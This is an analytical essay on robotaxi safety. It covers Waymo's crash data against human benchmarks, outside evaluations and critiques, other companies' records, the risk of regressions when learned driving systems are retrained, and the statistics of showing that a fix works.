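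Most of these conditions are demanding only because they apply all at once. The one on negligence treats the car as courts treat a person. In his slides, Koopman (2024) argued that statistics have no bearing on whether a driver was negligent in a particular crash, since a good record does not entitle anyone to run a red light. A reader of his school-bus essay objected that nearly everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and asked whether a few rare failures were worth accepting in return for far fewer deaths. Koopman came close to agreeing for extreme cases, writing in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that if robotaxis were already 100 times safer than people, it would be hard to justify holding them back until they were 1,000 times safer. His objection applies mainly to cars that are about as safe as human drivers, when it is very uncertain whether they are slightly safer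 or slightly more dangerous.

Nobody consented to human drivers either, so a lack of consent alone cannot justify requiring machines to crash less often than people do. It does give those who bear the risk a reasonable claim not to end up worse off, which supports Koopman's condition about shifting risk more than it supports a stricter overall limit.

### The choice to deploy

A tired driver also chooses to drive, but often has a shift to finish and no other way home. A company can plan a launch for months with its test results available, and it earns money from the rides while strangers bear part of the risk. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) warned Congress that companies had strong incentives to cut corners at other road users' expense, and that existing rules put no meaningful limits on them.

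His clearest example came from Austin, where Waymo refused the school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. Koopman noted that the company could have put safety drivers in its cars or kept them away from the buses, whose positions are available online. He argued that a person who had passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and suggested a points system for fleets that would force a company to suspend or restrict its service.

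A points system would have to account for how much further a fleet drives than a person. In late 2025 Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, one violation every 26 million miles would add up to four a year. A Californian can lose their licence for four points in twelve months, but most people drive only about 12,000 miles in that time. Regulators would have to count violations per mile, or any large fleet would eventually lose its permit however well it drove. Koopman believed Waymo's violation rate around school buses was much worse than people's, which would make his case stronger than the raw count does.

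Keeping the cars off the road is also a choice, and Templeton's point that delay leads to deaths applies if the cars are safer. Because a company is free to choose, it has to justify its decision with evidence, but that does not settle how safe the cars have to be.

A shared failure can get worse as a fleet grows, and the company decides how many cars to run. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the San Francisco outage. Cummings and Koopman both called afterwards for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A similar rule would not make sense for human drivers, because they don't share one another's faults.

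### Limiting the spread and stopping the fleet

The usual reply is that companies can contain shared failures in ways that are not possible with human error. They can install an update on a few cars first, and they can take the whole fleet off the road at once.

Staged release works well for common faults. Suppose a company tries an update on 50 of its 1,000 cars for ten days, and the update has a fault that each car triggers independently on 1 per cent of days. The trial covers 500 car-days, so the probability of at least one failure is above 99 per cent. The company can then withdraw the update before the other 950 cars receive it.

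The same trial would probably miss a fault that only a citywide event triggers. If such events happen on 1 per cent of days, a ten-day trial has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The trial would have to run for almost 300 days to have a 95 per cent chance. Staged release is therefore least likely to catch the faults that cause the worst days, so engineers have to look for those in simulations and emergency drills.

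Stopping a fleet is a more general protection. Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them misread some cones, whereas nobody can order every human driver in a city to stay at home for the same reason. Since the San Francisco outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company reduced its fleet before a storm flooded Bay Area streets that day and paused the service at about 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

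After Wuhan, Apollo Go stopped taking rides throughout the city, and four months later it returned only to some outer districts. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

However, stopping the cars can also be a failure. Cummings called stopping an important safety feature when a self-driving car cannot resolve its uncertainty, but warned that a stopped car can block a road for hours and keep out emergency vehicles. She described a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote centre. A company also needs a working network to halt its fleet remotely, and in Wuhan the lost connection apparently stopped the cars. A draft national standard in China would require cars to handle such a loss safely by themselves, 凤凰网科技 reported.

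## The case that fear of self-driving cars outruns the risk

People who think the public worries too much about self-driving cars focus on how often the cars have crashed, rather than on how shared faults and imperfect fixes might cause failures. Waymo publishes more crash data than any rival, but Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) noted that this openness has not overcome public distrust.

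### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 1,026 such crashes for average drivers and 185 for Waymo's cars, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. The figures below for airbags and serious injuries come from the same arithmetic.

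| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have made the cars look safer than they are. But if the fleet's true average over that distance were nine, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 2 per cent, and even nine would be about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

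Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so a driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi adds to Waymo's total. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The gap was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at intersections but can do little about being hit from behind. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviews Waymo's crash reports, examined 45 of the most serious crashes in 2025 and found few that were Waymo's fault. In the clearest of those, a wheel came off because of a mechanical failure.

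Waymo's researchers based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of these are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The researchers made no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

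### An outside check

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' research body, published *Rise of the machines*, a comparison that avoids estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They kept 736 of these after excluding incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm touching a car.

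The researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. Only 159 crashes met this test, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81 per cent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

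Austin was the exception, with a Waymo rate 3 per cent higher than the human one. But Waymo's rate was based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles, so one fewer would have put it at about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its own benchmark.

The two comparisons agree less closely than their headline figures do. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo concentrates on the dense streets its cars use most and adds unreported crashes. They also counted fewer injury crashes against Waymo's cars because they left out many minor complaints of pain. Depending on these choices, the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76 to 90 per cent, but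 the reduction in all reportable crashes is only 35 per cent.

A remaining weakness is that Waymo supplied the mileage for both comparisons. But the IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo's cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of the 50 million the company reported. That is hard to believe, because both investors and regulators follow the service's growth.

### The cost of waiting

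If the figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars prevent about 31 injury crashes for every ten million miles they drive in place of average drivers, as measured by Waymo's benchmark. This gives an estimate of the harm from delay that Templeton describes, although no particular victim can trace an injury to a city's decision to turn the cars away.

In *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017, before any company offered driverless rides to the public, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, modelled how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived,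 how fast people adopted them and how quickly they improved. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives over the long term in every combination they explored. Over 15 years it did so in nearly all of them.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and that self-driving cars take over another 2 per cent of all driving each year after launch. If they launch now, 10 per cent safer than people, and gain four percentage points a year until they are 90 per cent safer, they save about 292,000 lives over 30 years. If regulators hold them back for ten years and release them when they are 90 per cent safer, they save about 151,000 over the same period. Waiting saves fewer lives, even though the delayed cars reach 90 per cent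 ten years sooner, because the early cars already do a fifth of the driving when the delayed ones launch.

The early launch saves barely 100 lives in its first year, so nearly all of its advantage depends on people continuing to accept the cars. Suppose an accident in the fifth year leads to a ten-year ban, after which the cars return 90 per cent safer and start again from nothing. They then save only about 89,000 lives, far fewer than if regulators had waited. Anyone who argues for an early launch because people would die during a delay should therefore also care about avoiding accidents that would turn the public against the cars.

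Waymo's reported 82 per cent reduction in injuries already exceeds the 75 per cent that Kalra and Groves treated as a strict requirement. But they modelled deaths, and nobody yet has enough data to show that deaths have fallen by more than 75 per cent.

### Why unfamiliar risks frighten people more

Psychologists have known for decades that fear does not follow death counts. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of the public's view. People dread hazards that they cannot control, that could kill many at once, or whose benefits go to others. They also fear hazards that are new, hard to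 observe and poorly understood.

A robotaxi has most of these characteristics. It is new, its passengers cannot steer, and one fault may affect thousands of cars. Driving oneself is familiar and feels controllable, although drivers cannot control whether someone else runs a red light.

Slovic also argued that people treat accidents as signals. A train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse may follow. Teoh and colleagues named two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. More than 40,000 people a year die on US roads, but hardly any of those deaths affects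 confidence in human drivers as much.

Avoiding a dreaded risk can lead to more deaths when the alternative is more dangerous. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that Americans driving instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to about 350 additional deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 additional deaths over twelve months. According to Waymo's figures, someone who drives across San Francisco because they are afraid of robotaxis is making a similar mistake.

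The comparison is imperfect, since by 2001 flying had a long record of very few deaths per mile. Slovic also thought that ordinary people's idea of risk was richer than the experts' annual death counts, because it took account of factors such as catastrophe, consent and fairness. Some of the fear of self-driving cars is a response to failures that many cars could share, which average crash rates conceal. The crash figures show that, at least for injuries, it is unreasonable to fear a single Waymo ride more than the same ride with an average driver, but they don't settle whether it is reasonable to fear a failure across the whole fleet.

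### Zipper's objections

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), the transport writer David Zipper challenged the favourable reading of the figures. He interviewed independent researchers who thought the evidence too weak to support it. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to him point by point. Its author disclosed being married to a woman who works at Google, Waymo's sister company.

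Henry Liu, who directs a self-driving research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo chose what data to share and that he had seen no unbiased analysis. The Argument replied that anyone can download the crash reports and Waymo's mileage, and that the problem was a lack of outsiders willing to do the work. Six months later, the IIHS study provided an outside analysis. It also confirmed part of Liu's complaint, because the researchers had to read hundreds of partly redacted narratives by hand, a method they called unsustainable as fleets grow.

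Outsiders also know little about remote assistance. Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, objected to safety claims that leave out how much help the cars get from people. The crash record includes the effect of that help, so it fairly measures the service's safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about a much larger fleet with fewer helpers per car.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accepted that beating this average does not make a car safe, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considered the human standard far too low. Waymo uses a tougher model in simulation, a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot turn this model into a crash rate for real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

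Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with newer vehicles, which have better safety equipment than average. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than vehicles of all ages and 90 per cent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

Professional drivers would be another natural comparison. In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Waymo's side of the comparison consisted of three crashes. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, pointed out that in one of them an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla driver hit the line of cars at 98 mph. Leaving out that crash would have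 made the two rates equal. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

Liu objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The Argument replied that this makes the comparison harder for Waymo, since San Francisco's streets have more crashes per mile than the national average. Both may be right, because city streets have many crashes and fast roads have worse ones. Excluding freeways from both the Waymo and human data removes only part of the difference in roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, and the researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage by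 speed limit. Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo's cars made their errors with closed lanes.

Koopman estimated that robotaxis should do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis because they carry fewer people. He reasoned that a taxi carries one person half the time and two people the other half, while a robotaxi is empty half the time and otherwise carries one. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Doubling Waymo's rate of injury crashes to allow for this would give 0.56 per million miles, still 62 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also below the human rate, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

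When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been present at two fatal crashes. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told him that dividing the miles by the crashes gave a worse rate than that of average US drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death.

The Argument found a mismatch in this calculation. The US figure divides all miles by all deaths, so a death in a two-car collision counts once against the miles of both cars. Raifman's method counted each crash entirely against Waymo, even though one involved seven vehicles and the other three. By that method, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, compared with once every 63.5 million for Waymo. Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo about half a death in 127 million miles.

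These figures, corrected or not, are too small to be conclusive. Even if the cars had driven all 271 million miles without being involved in a death, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that their rate was below one death per 90 million miles, a limit barely better than the human average. Koopman thought a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths alone. The Argument considered the large fall in serious injuries enough reason to expect fewer deaths. That seems a reasonable bet as long as the cars stay on the kinds of road where the fall was recorded.

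Zipper also discussed Koopman's doubt about counting miles driven by old software toward new software's record. How much of the old record still applies after an update depends on how engineers repair a learned system.

### Whether safer cars would mean fewer crashes

Zipper's broader objection was that a lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes. If self-driving cars crash 20 per cent less often per mile but increase total driving by 30 per cent, crashes rise by 4 per cent, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. Cheap, comfortable rides might well encourage longer trips, and the cars also travel empty between passengers.

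At Waymo's reported rate of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, however, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injuries increased. The argument is weaker for trips that replace public transport. Buses and trains are very safe, so each passenger who leaves one for a robotaxi takes on more risk, however well the car drives.

Zipper also argued that other measures would save lives more cheaply, such as devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on the size of SUVs, protected bike lanes and automatic traffic cameras. He noted that Helsinki and Oslo, which had no robotaxis, had each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. The Argument replied that robotaxis cost taxpayers nothing, so a city need not choose between them and bike lanes. That answers his point about money but not his other worry, that politicians might cite self-driving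 cars as a reason to put off unpopular measures such as lower speed limits. If they did, the roads could end up more dangerous than they might have been, even if the cars saved lives on their own trips.

### Other companies' records

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, and it does not transfer to other companies because their cars use different software and sensors. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explained, US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo's rivals had not published adequate mileage data, so nobody could calculate their crash rates.

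Amazon's Zoox runs robotaxis with no steering wheel. In August 2026 it published its method for deciding that they are safe. The company adds up the estimated risks from software, vehicle and operations and compares the total with US crash data. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), it aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but has not defined the phrase or published the rate its fleet achieves. Zoox had driven about three million autonomous miles, and NHTSA had logged 123 collisions by March, or 41 per million miles. That is about ten times the human rate in the IIHS study, but the comparison is unfair because Teoh and colleagues judged only ten of the 53 Zoox crashes they examined serious enough that a person might have reported them.

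Tesla's figures are even harder to interpret. Its robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla reports one minor collision every 229,000 miles for people driving its cars. Headlines said that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people, or eight times as often by a national estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. But EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) noted that the national estimate counts only police-reported crashes.

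If a person would have reported all 14 crashes, Tesla's rate would be 17.5 per million miles, about five times the human rate that IIHS calculated for Austin. With only three reported, it would be about the same as the human rate. Tesla redacts its crash reports so heavily that outsiders cannot easily tell which figure is closer to the truth. Carscoops added that each car had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, so even a good rate would not have shown how the cars perform without one.

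In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). On Waymo's benchmark, an average driver would have about a one in four chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so the claim is weak evidence of safety even if it is accurate. Four months later, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether that record is good or terrible.

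## Whether a learned driving system can be repaired like ordinary software

Engineers have decades of experience repairing software that people wrote line by line, and many of their fixes still fail. Retraining a neural network is a newer kind of repair, and researchers know much less about how often it works.

### Repairing ordinary software

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in large software systems caused trouble for customers. Most rarely did. About a third caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures, as Fenton and Neil (1999) noted in *Software metrics*.

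Adams took into account that a fix can introduce new faults. He concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer would usually do better to install a fix only after the fault had caused trouble.

A robotaxi company cannot wait as long, because the running time of all its cars adds up. If Waymo's 4,488 cars ran day and night, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of running time would cause one about every 13 months. A thousand such faults would together cause more than two failures a day.

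Rare faults also take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a command and control system whose testers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Progress slows in the same way in the fault-removal model described earlier, and both calculations ignore bad fixes. Littlewood and Strigini warned that bad fixes can't be ignored in safety-critical software, because nothing limits how much damage one can do.

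Bad fixes are common. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Fixes were most often wrong, at 39 per cent, for faults in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Lack of familiarity seems to have contributed, since 27 per cent of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files concerned. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, traced cases in which fixing one regression introduced the next.

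A company fixing a dangerous fault in a car probably tests the result more thoroughly than most operating-system developers do, but those developers could at least read the code they were changing.

### Why retraining is harder to control

A neural network calculates its output from a great many weights, numbers that training adjusts together. If a network mistakes a row of cones for the edge of the next lane, engineers cannot fix the error by finding and correcting a single weight. They can train the network on more examples of closed lanes, but this changes weights that the network also uses for kerbs, barriers and parked lorries.

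Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this side effect in networks that label photographs. They counted regressions, which they call "negative flips", meaning images that the old network labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Each copy labelled 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 per cent of them. If the differences were evenly split, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5 per cent of the images and correct as many, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Replacing an old design with a far more accurate one still caused new errors on about 3 per cent.

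The researchers reduced regressions by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had got right. In one test this cut regressions from 6.44 per cent of images to 2.35 per cent, though the error rate was slightly higher than with ordinary retraining. Averaging the outputs of several networks cut regressions to 1.70 per cent, but required about 16 times as many weights. Only keeping the old network eliminated regressions completely, and that left its errors unrepaired. Regressions in driving systems have the same cause, but these percentages do not apply to them because driving failures are much rarer than mislabelled photographs.

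Retraining one network in a car can also disrupt another, because one network's output is often another's input. A perception network may pass the planner a long list of numbers that represents the scene, and after retraining it may represent the same truck with a different list. If the planner stays fixed, an update that improves perception can make the driving worse. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept the planner fixed and added a small layer that translates the new numbers into the old format. In their hardest test, this kept more than 91 per cent of the original driving score, and the layer took under an hour to train, compared with 22 hours for retraining. Losing up to 9 per cent of a driving score would be far too much for a robotaxi, so a company using this method would still have to test the whole system again.

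Waymo trains large models that are too slow to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to copy them. This adds another step at which a correction could be lost, because the smaller models may not pick up a correction made to a large one.

Waymo has tried to make its system easier to inspect by keeping explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which other software can check, alongside its networks' internal numbers. A pure "end-to-end" system instead uses a single network to turn sensor readings into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's software work, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems was risky, since "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo sells the alternative, so he has an interest in saying this. But Waymo has also moved towards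 fewer, larger networks, after finding that its many separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights had become impossible to maintain. Separate models are easier to repair one at a time, but engineers have to keep all of them working together.

Some fixes avoid retraining. After the Phoenix pole crash, Waymo corrected its map as well as its software, and after the Bay Area errors it kept its cars off freeways for more than a month. Engineers can predict the effects of such changes much better than the effects of retraining, but keeping cars away from a problem does not teach them to handle it.

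Retraining is also least dependable where examples are few. Koopman's example is the stop sign, which means one thing on a post, another on the side of a school bus and another in a crossing guard's hand. A network trained on millions of signs on posts may have had very few examples on buses, and correcting its response to one bus does not guarantee the right response to the next.

### What happened when researchers updated driving models

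*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) is one of the most direct tests of how updates affect a learned planner. The researchers treated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as if they were already in service and trained each one further on recorded driving. The new data came in seven successive groups, with labels such as "following a lead vehicle" and "waiting for a pedestrian". Afterwards each planner drove 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. It passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made reasonable progress.

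The researchers compared several ways of updating the network. Full retraining changed every weight. A second method, which took less computation, froze the original network and trained only a small add-on. A third, called replay, trained the add-on while mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group.

| Planner and method | Passed before | Lost | Gained | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
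| PlanTF, full retraining | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, add-on | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF, add-on with replay | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner, full retraining | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, add-on | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
| Diffusion Planner, add-on with replay | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

In the main set of 24 runs, no method measurably improved the planner it started from. Replay prevented much of the damage, and nearly all of it in Diffusion Planner.

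A single PlanTF update changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios outside its own training group, although the overall pass rate fell by no more than six percentage points. Some of these changes are due to chance variation between training runs, since two runs that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

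Training on scenes labelled "stationary" did most of the harm to Diffusion Planner. After the add-on trained on this group, the planned path in the other six groups was on average about eight to ten metres further from the recorded driver's path, whether the stationary group came first, fourth or last. When another group followed, training on it largely undid the damage, so a check at the end would have missed a version that was briefly much worse.

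The choice of release test also mattered. Comparing a planned path with a recorded human one takes little computation, and by that measure six of the 12 updated PlanTF models were better than the original. When the models drove in simulation, all 12 scored lower than the original, though some of the drops were too small for the test to detect reliably. A company that relied on the path comparison would have released six models that probably drove worse.

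These are small research planners, and nobody chose the training data to fix a particular failure. A company would also reject a bad update and try again, which the experiment did not allow. In a larger test with 630 scenarios, every final model included still scored below its starting point. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but produced no gain. The experiment suggests that new data alone does not improve a planner, and that developers have to protect old abilities deliberately.

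Other researchers have tried to target the training more precisely. *CorrectAD* (2025) describes a system that analyses a planner's failures, generates artificial video of similar scenes, and retrains the planner on the old and new data together. Including the old data serves the same purpose as replay.

### How companies look for regressions

Developers guard against regressions mainly with a growing library of test scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* calls for a report on each candidate release, with new scenarios listed separately from those carried over from earlier releases and any regressions highlighted. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes simulation as Waymo's source of regression tests. The company also drives on closed courses and public roads, and uses results from the road to check that the simulation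 is realistic.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict these checks are. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that Waymo describes a rigorous release process for every software change but does not publish the specific requirements. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo's readiness review covers major software upgrades. But Waymo presumably decides which upgrades count as major, and a small amount of retraining can have large effects.

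In the car itself, Waymo relies on the separate layer that checks each planned path. That layer gives less protection if it tends to make mistakes in the same scenes as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path at one closed lane in 10,000, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million closed lanes. But if the planner's errors mostly happen in scenes that are also hard for the checker, and the checker misses half of the dangerous paths, one gets through every 20,000 closed lanes.

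Littlewood and Strigini reported that, in experiments with programs written by separate teams, using several together improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the others are more likely to fail on the same input. Fog, glare and badly placed cones are probably hard inputs for driving software.

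Staged release provides another check, though as the earlier example of a citywide event showed, it mostly catches faults that are common.

### How many clean encounters show that a fix worked

Suppose engineers change the software to fix a fault, then test the new version *n* times in the situation that used to trigger it, and it never fails. If it still had a probability *p* of failing each time, the chance of passing all *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

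Engineers therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that a fault now causes fewer than one failure in 1,000. An unfixed fault that causes one failure in 1,000 encounters would have a 14 per cent chance of causing none in 2,000. If the situation comes up once every 10,000 miles, 3,000 encounters take 30 million miles, or about 15 weeks at Waymo's pace of late 2025.

If the failure reappears during the check, the requirement goes up:

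| Failures during the check | 95% upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

A test with no failures after a fix can mislead engineers who don't know how common the fault was beforehand. One failure in 1,000 encounters is consistent with any true rate from about one in 180 to one in 40,000. If the true rate were one in 40,000, there would be about a 93 per cent chance of no failures in 3,000 encounters, even if the fix did nothing.

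Simulation can supply 3,000 encounters much faster than driving, but the limit then applies only to the simulated situations. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases have to match real use statistically before anyone can draw conclusions about reliability. Engineers who simulate one closed lane 3,000 times with slightly different cone positions learn a lot about that lane but less about other closed lanes.

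The large mileages that people often quote in arguments about self-driving cars come from the same arithmetic. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argued that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. Using the more recent figure of about 80 million miles per death gives 240 million. The requirement is therefore roughly 250 million miles, and a single death raises it by more than half.

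Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles are in that range, but they include fatal crashes, and the cars did not drive them all on the same software.

### The fly-fix-fly objection

Aerospace engineers use the phrase "fly-fix-fly" for operating a system, fixing each problem that appears, and operating it again. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, accepted that this can improve safety. They thought it worked best when a carefully engineered system was already nearly perfect and the fixes did not change its design much. They objected to using it as proof that a car is safe.

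They argued that if a company may remove every fixed failure from its record, then no number of failures can count against it. Removing a failure would be fair only if the company could show that it had found the root cause, which they considered especially hard when the fix is retraining. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so without other evidence the company would have to reset its count of failure-free miles to zero after every fix.

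How a company counts makes a large difference. For example, a fleet might drive 100 million miles and have ten serious failures. The company might fix each one and release the last fix five million miles before the end.

| How the company counts | Failures | Miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every fixed failure | 0 | 100 million | 3 |
| Keeps every failure | 10 | 100 million | 17 |
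| Counts only miles since the last fix | 0 | 5 million | 60 |

The first count assumes that every fix worked and broke nothing else. The last assumes that nothing learned from the older software applies to the new version. That is usually too pessimistic, but the last count is the only one that relies on the current software alone. The second count, which keeps every failure, is a reasonable compromise if updates on the whole make the cars no worse, but that is part of what the company is trying to prove.

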